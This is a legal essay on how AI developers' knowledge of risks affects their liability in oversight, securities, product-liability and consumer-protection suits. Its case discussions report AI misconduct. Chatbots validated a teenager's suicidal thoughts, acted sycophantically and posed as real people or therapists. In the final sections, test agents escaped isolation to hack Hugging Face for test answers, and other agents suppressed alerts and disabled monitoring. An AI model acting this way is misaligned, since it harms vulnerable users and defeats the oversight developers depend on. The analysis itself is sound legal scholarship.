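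The modern rule comes from *In re Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a healthcare company, had paid about $250 million after a federal investigation into payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Shareholders blamed the directors for not preventing this. Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement that gave the company no money, because the claim was so weak. But he wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure that important information reaches them. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that directors are liable if they do either of two things:

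- they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting important risks to the board; or
- they have such a system but consciously ignore it, including any "red flags" it brings them.

In both cases the plaintiffs must prove bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Showing that they should have known of the danger, or even that they were grossly negligent, is not enough.

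*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned a board with no system for monitoring food safety. Listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream killed three people in 2015, and the company had to recall all its products. According to the complaint, managers had repeatedly received alarming test results and inspection reports, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of them. The board had no food safety committee and no regular time for discussing the subject. The directors answered that the company complied with food regulations and that managers briefed them on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and the board had to make some effort of its own to monitor it. The case later settled for $60 million.

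Blue Bell's former president, Paul Kruse, also faced fraud charges, but in 2022 the jury could not agree on a verdict. He then pleaded guilty to the misdemeanour that requires no proof of knowledge and paid a $100,000 fine.

The Boeing suit alleged both kinds of failure. In October 2018 a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after flight-control software, acting on one faulty sensor, repeatedly pushed its nose down. Another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, bringing the death toll to 346. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that managers had no procedure for reporting safety problems to the directors. They also alleged that the board treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem and left the aircraft flying. In 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn, who had to assume that the allegations were true, ruled that the suit could proceed against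 the directors on both grounds. The directors settled for $237.5 million without admitting wrongdoing.

For the chatbot company, the result would depend on whether the testers' report reached the directors and how they responded. If the directors had never arranged to hear about safety tests, shareholders could argue that they had no reporting system. If the report was in the board papers and the directors knowingly ignored it, it was a red flag. But if they read it, questioned the safety team and decided in good faith that the risk was acceptable, they would probably win even if the decision was terrible. The rule therefore gives boards a reason to ask for bad news, unlike California's managing-agent rule for punitive damages, which encourages them to avoid it.

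Officers owe a similar duty. In a 2023 case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that officers must watch for red flags within their own areas and report them upward. A head of safety who deliberately kept the testers' report from the board could therefore be liable to the company.

### Why these suits usually fail, and who gets the money

Allen called this possibly the hardest theory in corporate law to win on. Besides proving bad faith, shareholders generally have to show that at least half of the current directors could not fairly decide whether the company should sue, for example because they would probably be liable themselves. They must usually show this before discovery. They can inspect some of the company's records first, which is how the lawyers in *Marchand* learned what was missing from the minutes. In 2025 Delaware limited that right mostly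 to formal documents such as minutes and board papers, so an incriminating email between executives is now harder to get at this stage.

Directors of AI developers may have a further defence, because Delaware courts distinguish between ignoring violations of the law and misjudging a business risk. In 2009 they refused to hold Citigroup's directors liable for missing the dangers of subprime mortgages. Blue Bell and Boeing worked under detailed safety regulations, whereas much of what a chatbot does falls under no specific safety rule. Directors could therefore argue that releasing a risky model was a business decision, though that argument weakens as legislatures pass AI safety laws. Martin Petrin, a professor of corporate governance, writes in *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (2026) that judges have so far given little or no guidance on how directors' duties apply to AI.

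Money from a derivative suit goes to the company, minus the lawyers' fees. Boeing received the $237.5 million, which came from its directors' insurers and amounted to about 40 cents a share. The families of the people who died had to bring their own claims. The duty of oversight therefore does not compensate victims, and it affects directors mostly through embarrassment and years of litigation.

Such claims can still produce large settlements. In a case that was not about AI, Meta shareholders accused Zuckerberg and other current and former directors and officers of letting the company violate a 2012 federal privacy order. The defendants settled on the second day of trial in July 2025, for a sum later reported as $190 million.

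### Telling investors that a product is safe

Investors can also sue for their own losses if a company deceived them. Under the main federal rule on securities fraud, they must show that the company knowingly or with extreme recklessness made a false or misleading statement about something important, and that they lost money when the truth came out. Staying silent about a risk does not by itself break the rule, but leaving out facts that make a statement misleading can. The damages go to the investors, not to the company as in a derivative suit.

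After the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing issued a press release that assured the public the aircraft was safe. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces federal securities law, an internal review had already identified the flight-control software as a safety issue, and engineers were redesigning it. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, had edited and approved the release. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the commission's findings.

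Private investors face a stricter test at the start of a case. Their complaint must allege facts that make guilty knowledge at least as likely as any innocent explanation, normally before any discovery. Courts also dismiss claims based on statements too vague for an investor to rely on, such as "safety is our priority", but a statement that a model passed a particular test is specific enough to be false. Executives can protect themselves by disclosing risks, which is one reason share-offering documents, including Anthropic's, list so many.

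The closest examples among AI developers involve self-driving cars. In August 2025 shareholders sued Tesla and Musk, alleging that they had concealed a significant risk that Tesla's self-driving vehicles were dangerous. The suit followed the first public trial of Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, where videos showed some of them driving erratically. In 2024 a federal judge in California had dismissed an earlier suit over Tesla's claims about its self-driving technology, mainly because the complaint did not adequately show that the statements were false or that Musk knew they were. To get further, shareholders would need evidence like Boeing's internal review, dated before the public assurance and known to the person who gave it.

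## Knowledge in the chatbot injury cases

Megan Garcia's suit against Google and the developer of Character.AI shows how much the role of knowledge can vary within a single case. Her son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let all but one of Garcia's claims go forward. She was ruling on motions to dismiss, so she assumed that Garcia's allegations were true.

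Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023 and talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Garcia, alleged that he became addicted within months and thought the character he had fallen in love with was real. His therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media. Garcia also alleged that Google had known of the danger since 2021, when it refused to release the founders' earlier chatbot, LaMDA. Google employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to such a model's output.

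### What the companies had to know

The companies argued that they had no duty to keep Sewell from harming himself. In Florida, that duty usually falls only on someone who has taken custody of a person, as a hospital does, and Garcia's lawyers cited no authority for extending it to a company that merely controls an app. But Florida also imposes a duty of care on anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others, if they can control that risk. Judge Conway found the complaint "replete with allegations that Defendants were aware of the inherent risks", and held that this was enough. The rule requires only that the risk be foreseeable, but a company that was aware of a risk would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable.

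Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting, which means knowingly giving substantial help to someone else's wrongdoing. This claim requires actual knowledge, so it fails if Google was only careless or reckless in failing to find out, or only ignored red flags. Judge Conway compared the case to *Perlman v. Wells Fargo*, in which a bank's own fraud investigator had looked into a swindler's accounts and quickly noticed unusual activity. Garcia alleged that Google's internal research had revealed LaMDA's defects and that Character.AI was built on the same model. The judge reasoned that, if true, these allegations could plausibly support an inference that Google knew Character.AI was distributing a defective product.

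The help also had to be substantial. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to hold social media companies liable for terrorists' use of services that were open to everyone. According to the complaint, Google's cloud computing was different because Google tailored it to Character.AI's needs and the chatbot could not have existed without it.

Google objected that nobody can aid and abet a strict liability wrong, because strict liability does not require knowledge. Judge Conway replied that a helper can still know of a defect even though the maker need not. Character.AI could therefore be liable for a defective chatbot without knowing of any danger, while Google could be liable for helping only if it actually knew of the danger.

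Garcia also had a way to hold Google liable that did not depend on what Google knew. The maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into a product and thereby made that product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had built the underlying model and helped integrate it into the app. Publishing technology that Character.AI later imitated would not have been enough for liability under this rule.

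Garcia's own knowledge also mattered, because in Florida a plaintiff who already understood the danger cannot win a failure-to-warn claim. Such a plaintiff would have learned nothing new from a warning. Garcia alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known how dangerous it was, and the judge accepted that allegation as sufficient.

### What Google did after 2021

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman criticised the ruling. He pointed out that Judge Conway could not consider evidence about what Google did after its 2021 decision or how Character.AI later changed the model. If Google believed either company had fixed the problem, it did not actually know that the product was defective.

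The objection is a fair argument against letting the claim succeed, but it doesn't justify dismissing the claim at the outset. Discovery exists to produce that evidence, most of which was in the companies' own files. Google could have submitted the evidence and asked for summary judgment.

The inference that Google had actual knowledge looks thin, though. The bank's investigator had examined the swindler's own accounts, whereas Google's researchers had studied an earlier model before Character.AI existed. They could have known that people read too much into a chatbot's words without knowing what another company would sell to teenagers, or with what safeguards. Garcia would have needed evidence that someone at Google had looked at Character.AI itself. Any such evidence would probably date from 2023, when Google provided the company with cloud services in exchange for a convertible note, a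 loan that can turn into shares, because a careful lender would have asked about safety. Google's deal with Character.AI in August 2024 came too late, because Sewell had died six months earlier.

The case settled, so it will not establish whether Google or Character.AI knew of the risk. The order remains influential, but it does not bind other courts and contains no finding that either company had that knowledge.

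### Products, services and speech

Strict product liability applies only to products, and Character.AI argued that its chatbot was a service. Courts generally refuse to treat ideas as products. In *Wilson v. Midway Games*, for example, a mother failed to hold a video game company strictly liable after a player allegedly imitated the game and stabbed her son. But a Florida trial court had treated Lyft's app as a product in a suit by a person hit by a Lyft driver, because the plaintiff claimed that the app's design distracted the driver.

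Judge Conway applied the same distinction, holding that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from its design rather than from the ideas it expressed. Garcia complained about what the characters said to her son, including sexual remarks and comments about suicide. But she also complained that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters seem human by having them stutter and appear to type.

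Goldman calls this distinction "illusory", because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does. He has a point about the stutter, which is both a design choice and part of what the character says. The age check is much easier to separate from the conversation. Goldman argued that an app cannot be defective for lacking one, because the Constitution forbids governments to require one. That argument weakened a month later, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check visitors' ages.

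National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that OpenAI has likewise described ChatGPT as a "software based service", and says that a court's agreement would be "dispositive". Such a ruling would end the strict liability claims, but people could still sue over a negligent service. Knowledge matters least under strict liability, so if OpenAI won this point, evidence of what it knew would become more important.

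Plaintiffs may not need a general answer to the question. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, observes that courts have begun to ask whether particular features work like the parts of an ordinary product, such as its warnings or safety mechanisms. This approach also makes it easier for plaintiffs to propose a better design. Nobody can trace a chatbot's answer to a particular line of code, so it is hard to say which part of the model should have been different. A plaintiff can instead propose a safeguard around the model, such as software that ends a dangerous conversation.

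The companies' broadest defence was that the First Amendment protected the right of Character.AI's users to receive what the chatbot wrote. Judge Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She relied partly on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Barrett wondered whether a company that leaves decisions to an AI model is expressing anything itself. Goldman thinks Conway was plainly wrong, because stringing words together is the definition of speech.

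If higher courts side with Goldman, plaintiffs may have to prove much more about the company's state of mind. For instance, the First Amendment generally protects someone who urges others to break the law unless the speaker intended to produce imminent lawless action. Few plaintiffs could show that a developer had that intent.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their law firm calls the suit the first wrongful death case against the company (Edelson, 2026). They allege that the GPT-4o model made Adam psychologically dependent on it, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In October 2025 they amended their complaint to accuse OpenAI of intentional misconduct, which could justify punitive damages but is harder to prove than negligence.

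The Raines allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into one week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google event. The shortened testing mainly supports constructive knowledge, because the family can argue that proper testing would have exposed the danger. It would show wilful blindness only if OpenAI had cut the tests to avoid seeing a result it expected, and the alleged motive of beating Google suggests haste instead. However, if safety staff told managers what a week of testing would miss and the managers launched anyway, a jury could find conscious disregard.

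The family also relies on changes to OpenAI's rules for its models. According to the amended complaint, guidelines from 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, OpenAI instructed it to stay in the conversation instead. In February 2025, two months before Adam died, OpenAI took suicide off its list of prohibited topics and instructed the model to take care in risky situations.

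These changes are better evidence of knowledge than the shortened tests, because whoever wrote them had to think about suicidal users. But they do not show that OpenAI considered the new rules more dangerous. The company could say it was trying to avoid flat refusals, which can leave a desperate person with nobody to talk to. The drafts and the emails about them would probably show why OpenAI made the changes.

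The Raines allege that OpenAI's own software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence. The flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by the following April. If no employee read them, they are weak evidence that OpenAI actually knew about Adam. But *AI Product Liability* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, notes that the pleadings also raise the question of whether such signals should have changed how the product behaved. On that theory, ChatGPT could be defective because its software detected a crisis and nothing happened, whether or not anyone read the flags. The flags would also help to show that a safer design was feasible.

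OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and also blamed his misuse of it, including what it called "unforeseeable use". Its terms required anyone under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibited users from getting around its safeguards. The claim that the use was unforeseeable seems weak, because a company that writes rules about suicide and builds software to detect self-harm must expect some users to raise the subject.

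It is less clear whether OpenAI expected its safeguards to fail. Around the time the family sued, the company said publicly that it had "learned over time" that the safeguards could be less reliable in long conversations. The statement came four months after Adam's death, so it does not establish what OpenAI knew while he was alive. His parents would need to find out when the company learned this.

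### The coordinated cases in San Francisco

In San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), an order of 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated 12 similar suits as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431. Some reports counted 13, probably because the lawyers' list included a case he left out for lack of proper notice. OpenAI supported coordination, and Adam's father opposed it. The cases were paused, which delayed any ruling on whether the allegations about OpenAI's knowledge were sufficient.

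Seven of the suits, filed in November 2025, allege that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", as Fortune (2025) reported. A sycophantic chatbot tells users what they want to hear. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, alleges that OpenAI's strategy is to release powerful products and learn from what happens. If so, the company expected to discover some dangers only after launch, which would strengthen the case for a duty to warn existing users of each danger it found.

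According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), five of the eight cases that the lawyers first asked to coordinate concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Four rely on negligence per se, which treats the violation of a safety statute as negligence. The lawyers' petition cites California's laws against involuntary manslaughter and assisting suicide. The assisted suicide law is an awkward basis for a negligence claim because it applies only to someone who "deliberately" aids, advises or encourages a suicide. The families may be trying to avoid an argument about reasonable care, but using this law may require them to make a harder argument about intent.

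In July, the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that the group of about two dozen suits could grow to 50 or more, and Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, wrote that the litigation could last for years. By 1 December, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 suits before him, and the parties were still arguing about whether ChatGPT is a product, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In April, a federal judge refused to dismiss a related suit over a man who killed his mother and himself. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes a dispute about whether that suit duplicated one in state court, a question that has no bearing on what OpenAI knew.

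The later a user was injured, the easier it is to prove that OpenAI had notice. Two weeks after Adam died, the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too sycophantic. Someone injured the following summer can use that withdrawal as proof that OpenAI already knew of the problem, but the Raines cannot use it to prove what the company knew before Adam's death.

KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* includes the story of the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. By then, OpenAI had faced the Raines' suit for eight months and the other seven suits for five months. OpenAI could hardly claim that nobody had warned it, though the suits do not prove that ChatGPT was dangerous. Mathias's father told reporters that his son would not have touched ChatGPT if he had known of a risk. The family will need evidence of that kind to show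 that a warning would have made a difference.

### The states' claims that OpenAI deceived the public

Knowledge plays a different role in the states' lawsuits against OpenAI. Florida and Texas have sued, as have Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, which all filed on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that these last eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety. The states point to the app's age ratings, which suggested that it was suitable for children of 12 or 13, and to an unfulfilled pledge to spend more computing power on safety research. They cite whistleblowers as evidence that OpenAI should have known of the dangers. OpenAI answers that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

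An injured user's lawyer asks whether OpenAI knew enough to make ChatGPT safer. The states' lawyers can compare what OpenAI knew with what it promised the public, as New Mexico's lawyers did in the case against Meta. The states also do not have to prove that ChatGPT caused anyone's death, so they avoid OpenAI's main defence against the Raines, which is that ChatGPT did not cause the death.

Not knowing about a risk may not protect the company from a claim of deceptive advertising. The Federal Trade Commission has long treated an advertiser's factual claim as deceptive if the advertiser had no reasonable basis for it, and many state courts follow this approach. If OpenAI called ChatGPT safe for teenagers without testing it on the kinds of conversation teenagers have, the lack of tests could make the claim deceptive. In an ordinary negligence case, by contrast, the plaintiff would have to show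 what the tests would have found.

Knowledge can also affect the penalties. Florida allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law, and defines a violation as wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive. If a court counted 100,000 misled customers as separate violations, the maximum would be $1 billion. Idaho makes the same kind of knowledge part of the violation itself, so the state would lose that claim without it.

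The states will have difficulty finding statements that are specific enough. They also accuse OpenAI of falsely calling ChatGPT "trustworthy and reliable". A judge might dismiss that description as too vague, but an age rating is more specific.

In *Garcia*, the alleged deception came from the chatbots, many of which insisted they were real people or licensed therapists. Judge Conway let that claim proceed under Florida's consumer protection law. Goldman objected that a character's lines are entertainment, not marketing. That objection doesn't apply to statements OpenAI's own managers made to parents.

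OpenAI could also invoke Section 230, as Meta has. It probably protects chatbot developers much less than social media platforms, because the developers' own models write the answers. Judge Conway did not address it, and the defence is highly unlikely to succeed, according to National Law Review. But Section 230 can defeat a claim about false promises of safety when the danger comes from someone else. In September 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit that accused Google of advertising its app store as safe while it was full of other companies' cryptocurrency scam apps, though the plaintiffs may try again, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. Character.AI would have a better argument than OpenAI, because its users can write their own characters, but Garcia alleged that even those characters depend mainly on the company's programming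 and training data.

### Winning against a bankrupt developer

Proving what a developer knew does little for plaintiffs if the developer cannot pay damages. Character.AI, which investors once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In early December the company said that a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval.

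Even if Character.AI had no other debts, that price would cover only five awards the size of the $6 million Kaley won against Meta and YouTube. Lenders with a claim on particular assets normally get paid from those assets first, and injured people share what is left with the other creditors. Insurance may add some money. Buyers in such sales usually try to acquire the business free of old claims, as the new General Motors did in 2009.

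Evidence against executives is worth even less to a plaintiff if the company is liquidated. Federal bankruptcy law requires ordinary creditors to be paid before punitive damages, so a plaintiff who proves that the company's leaders consciously disregarded a danger may collect nothing extra.

A bankruptcy pauses suits against the bankrupt company but generally not against other defendants, which makes the claims against Google in *Garcia* more important. If the company behind Character.AI went bankrupt, another family suing over the product could still collect in full from Google by proving either that Google actually knew the product was defective or that it supplied a component, which requires no proof of knowledge.

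## Whether general warnings and published safety tests count as knowledge

Adam Raine's parents rely mainly on decisions that OpenAI made about one chatbot. Two lawsuits from November 2026 rely on much broader evidence, including executives' predictions that AI could destroy civilisation and companies' own reports of models misbehaving. The strength of such evidence depends largely on how closely it matches the harm in the case.

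### How specific a warning must be

Courts don't expect a company to foresee exactly how an accident will happen. In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980), a driver had an epileptic seizure and crashed into a New York roadworks site that had no proper barrier. His car hit a worker and a kettle of liquid enamel heated to 400 degrees Fahrenheit, which set the worker on fire. The contractor argued that nobody could have foreseen such a freakish accident. New York's highest court upheld the verdict against it, because the general danger of a car entering the site was foreseeable.

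An AI developer could therefore be negligent even if nobody could have predicted the particular thing its model did. *Acting with AI* (2026) discusses the view that "alignment failures", in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, are foreseeable as a class. It accepts that this helps establish a duty of care, but objects that it does not settle how to divide fault between the developer and other people who contributed to the harm. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article about autonomous AI agents, argues that developers should not escape liability because the path from model to injury was novel or obscure, since they chose to build systems that are hard to predict. It would make a duty of care easier to establish, but would still have courts examine the facts closely when deciding whether the developer was careless and whether that caused the injury, which is where specific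 evidence matters most.

Suppose the company's chatbot encourages a user to harm himself, and he is seriously injured. The table shows what his lawyers could prove with four kinds of evidence, all from before the injury.

| Evidence | Negligence | Failure to warn | Punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chief executive said that AI may end humanity | Very little, because that is a different danger | Very little, because it gives users nothing to act on | Almost nothing by itself |
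| Research found that chatbots of this type tend to encourage self-harm | The risk was foreseeable, and a careful company would have tested for it | Often enough, if the injury would be serious | Seldom enough, unless managers avoided testing because they expected a bad result |
| Testers found that this chatbot did so in 1 of every 5,000 conversations with distressed users | The company knew of the risk, and a jury can weigh it against the cost of a safeguard | The company knew, and is left arguing that the risk was too small to mention | Possibly enough, if a senior manager knew and refused a reasonable safeguard |
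| Another family had reported the same failure | Strong evidence of notice, but not of how often the failure happens | Strong evidence, especially for a duty to warn existing users | Strong if managers received several credible reports and did nothing |

The lawyers could quote the chief executive's statement to contradict her if she testified that nobody had any reason to think AI needed careful testing. But it would not help a jury decide what she should have done. Under the Hand formula, jurors would need to know how much risk a particular safeguard would have removed, and they could not work that out from a forecast about the whole of humanity.

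Knowledge about a whole class of products can be enough for a failure-to-warn claim. In *Feldman*, the court thought that Lederle knew of the danger even though there was clinical evidence about related antibiotics but almost none about Declomycin itself. An AI developer might answer that models differ more than related antibiotics do, because a new round of training can remove a weakness, but that answer is good only if the developer tested the new model.

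A measured failure rate can be better evidence than a report of the same failure. The other family may be mistaken, and a single incident shows little about how often the failure occurs. A jury deciding whether the $2 million safeguard was worth buying would learn more from the testers' figures.

Those figures also show how a rare failure can be a probable danger, which matters for punitive damages. A single conversation has only a 1 in 500,000 chance of ending in serious injury, but over a year of 1 million conversations, the chance of at least one serious injury is about 86 per cent. An executive who understood the figures would know that somebody was likely to be seriously injured.

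### System cards and risk frameworks

A system card is convenient evidence for a plaintiff because it is public and the company wrote it. The hearsay rule does not keep it out, since a plaintiff can use a company's own statement against it. The company cannot rely on the same exception to offer the card in its defence, so it will usually need an engineer to testify about the tests. The plaintiff's lawyers can then ask the engineer about everything the card left out.

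Both sides in a lawsuit could use OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. In more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, its updated model behaved as OpenAI wanted 91 per cent of the time, up from 77 per cent for the previous version.

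The family of someone who later used the updated model could argue that OpenAI knew it still failed 9 per cent of these tests. OpenAI could answer that it looked for the problem, published the result and cut the failure rate by more than half. It could add that it deliberately tested the model on hard conversations, so failures in ordinary use would be much rarer. Both arguments seem fair, because the remaining failures show that OpenAI knew of the risk, while the improvement is evidence that it took care and did not consciously disregard the danger.

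Reports that AI laboratories published in 2026 would also prove knowledge of different things. In April, Anthropic announced that a new model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers, as the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The announcement shows that Anthropic knew what the model could do, but not that it expected the model to break into anyone's computer without instructions. In August, OpenAI reported that experimental models had bypassed the controls isolating them from the internet during cybersecurity tests, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). By November, according to California's attorney general, OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents. If another of its agents escapes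 from a test in the same way, OpenAI can hardly argue that the escape was unforeseeable.

A system card seldom works as a warning to ordinary users. In *Carruth*, the court thought that a warning could be inadequate if it was hard to notice in a seven-page pamphlet. Some system cards run to more than a hundred pages, and few distressed teenagers will read one. A business that builds its own product on the model has engineers who should read the card, so the developer has a better defence against a claim by that business. Publishing the card helps the developer most against a claim of fraudulent concealment, because it has not hidden a failure rate that it published. It may still have deceived parents if it told them something more reassuring.

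Testing can also protect a developer from punitive damages. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) observes that industry standards are emerging for red-teaming, risk analysis and outside audits, and suggests that a developer could cite its compliance with them to answer an accusation of recklessness.

Following the industry's standards is not a complete defence to negligence, however. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. *Operational Agency* argues that an AI developer that ignores its own risk signals is in a weaker position than the tug owner, who had only failed to supply the radios that would have warned of the storm.

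Most leading developers also publish risk frameworks, which describe the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards the company would then apply. If a developer releases a model without a promised safeguard, a plaintiff can cite the framework as the developer's own statement of the standard of care. California courts let juries consider a company's breach of its own rules, but the breach is not automatically negligent, because the rules may demand more than reasonable care.

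These frameworks mostly cover catastrophes such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks. The family of a user who killed himself could argue that the company prepared carefully for remote disasters but did less about a danger it could measure every week.

### *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic*

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from building more powerful AI. No court has yet ruled on their claims.

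The plaintiffs base much of their case on the defendants' own words. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that in the meantime "there will be great companies created". It also cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent, and Elon Musk, who said that AI could cause "civilization destruction". It quotes a milder statement from Mark Zuckerberg, who wrote of "making sure humanity maintains control" over superintelligence.

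The plaintiffs also cite a document that Anthropic filed on 10 November, before offering its shares to the public. They say Anthropic warned in it that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the entire insurance industry could underwrite. Lawyers check such documents closely, which makes the warning more considered than a remark in an interview. But companies list many risks in them to protect themselves, so the warning does not show that Anthropic considers a catastrophe likely.

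In an ordinary injury suit, these statements would prove very little, because neither Altman nor Amodei identified a defect in a product. Altman made his remark before OpenAI existed, and it sounds like a joke. Amodei's 25 per cent covers every developer's systems and every way AI could turn out badly.

But the nonprofits may not have to prove what anyone knew. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and generally does not require proof of knowledge or intent. The executives' statements therefore serve mainly as admissions that the technology is dangerous. Private plaintiffs who sue under this law can get court orders and their money back, but not damages.

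According to the website Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs call five practices unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves in repeated cycles;
- trying to build AI that matches or surpasses people at most mental tasks;
- deploying powerful models that could cause a catastrophe;
- deploying models that break into other people's computers; and
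- deploying models that their developers could lose control of.

Hacking is illegal, but no California statute outright prohibits a company from building a more capable model. The plaintiffs therefore argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or property of a whole community.

The nonprofits seek an order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best one on the day they sued, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). They also want to stop the companies from using AI to autonomously conduct or direct research on more capable systems.

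The plaintiffs must first show that they have standing, the right to bring the case. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to address the threat from AI, as Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where a doctors' association had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The companies could reply that a group founded to campaign about AI has only done its normal work.

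Causation looks harder to prove, because nobody can show in advance which company's model would cause a catastrophe, or that freezing five American developers would prevent one while others continued. The plaintiffs can answer that courts issue orders to prevent harm and need not wait for a disaster. That is true, but a judge will want evidence that the harm is likely and that the order would reduce it.

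The plaintiffs' strongest evidence on that point is a series of recent incidents, rather than the executives' forecasts. They allege, for example, that AI agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Such incidents could support an order about how companies test and monitor agents, but they are much weaker support for a freeze on all more capable models.

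In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt (2026) finds the evidence of safety problems persuasive, but notes that proving AI is dangerous is different from proving that a judge has authority to halt it. California judges can also decline to use the Unfair Competition Law to settle complex economic questions that a legislature or regulator could handle better. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers doubt such suits can succeed before a disaster.

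Florida made a narrower request in September, seeking an order that would bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). A judge could grant the order without deciding whether anyone should build more capable AI.

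### *California v. OpenAI*

Four days after the nonprofits sued, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July 2026 incident in which agents the company was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Xinhua reported that Hugging Face's investigation indicated the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

California Attorney General Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous in a flawed and exploitable testing environment". OpenAI will find it hard to deny knowing that the models could be dangerous, because it had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for years and was testing these models' hacking abilities when they escaped.

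Knowledge that the test environment was flawed matters more, because a careful developer tests a dangerous model in a secure environment. Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already escaped. If staff saw the signs, understood them and ignored them, OpenAI had actual knowledge. If they missed the signs, Bonta can show at most that OpenAI should have known. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. That account helps OpenAI against an accusation of deliberate disregard, but supports the allegation that its monitoring was poor.

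Bonta also cites OpenAI's own reports from the autumn. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. These reports came too late to prove what OpenAI knew in July, but they can help show that the danger continues, which matters because Bonta wants the court to change how OpenAI works.

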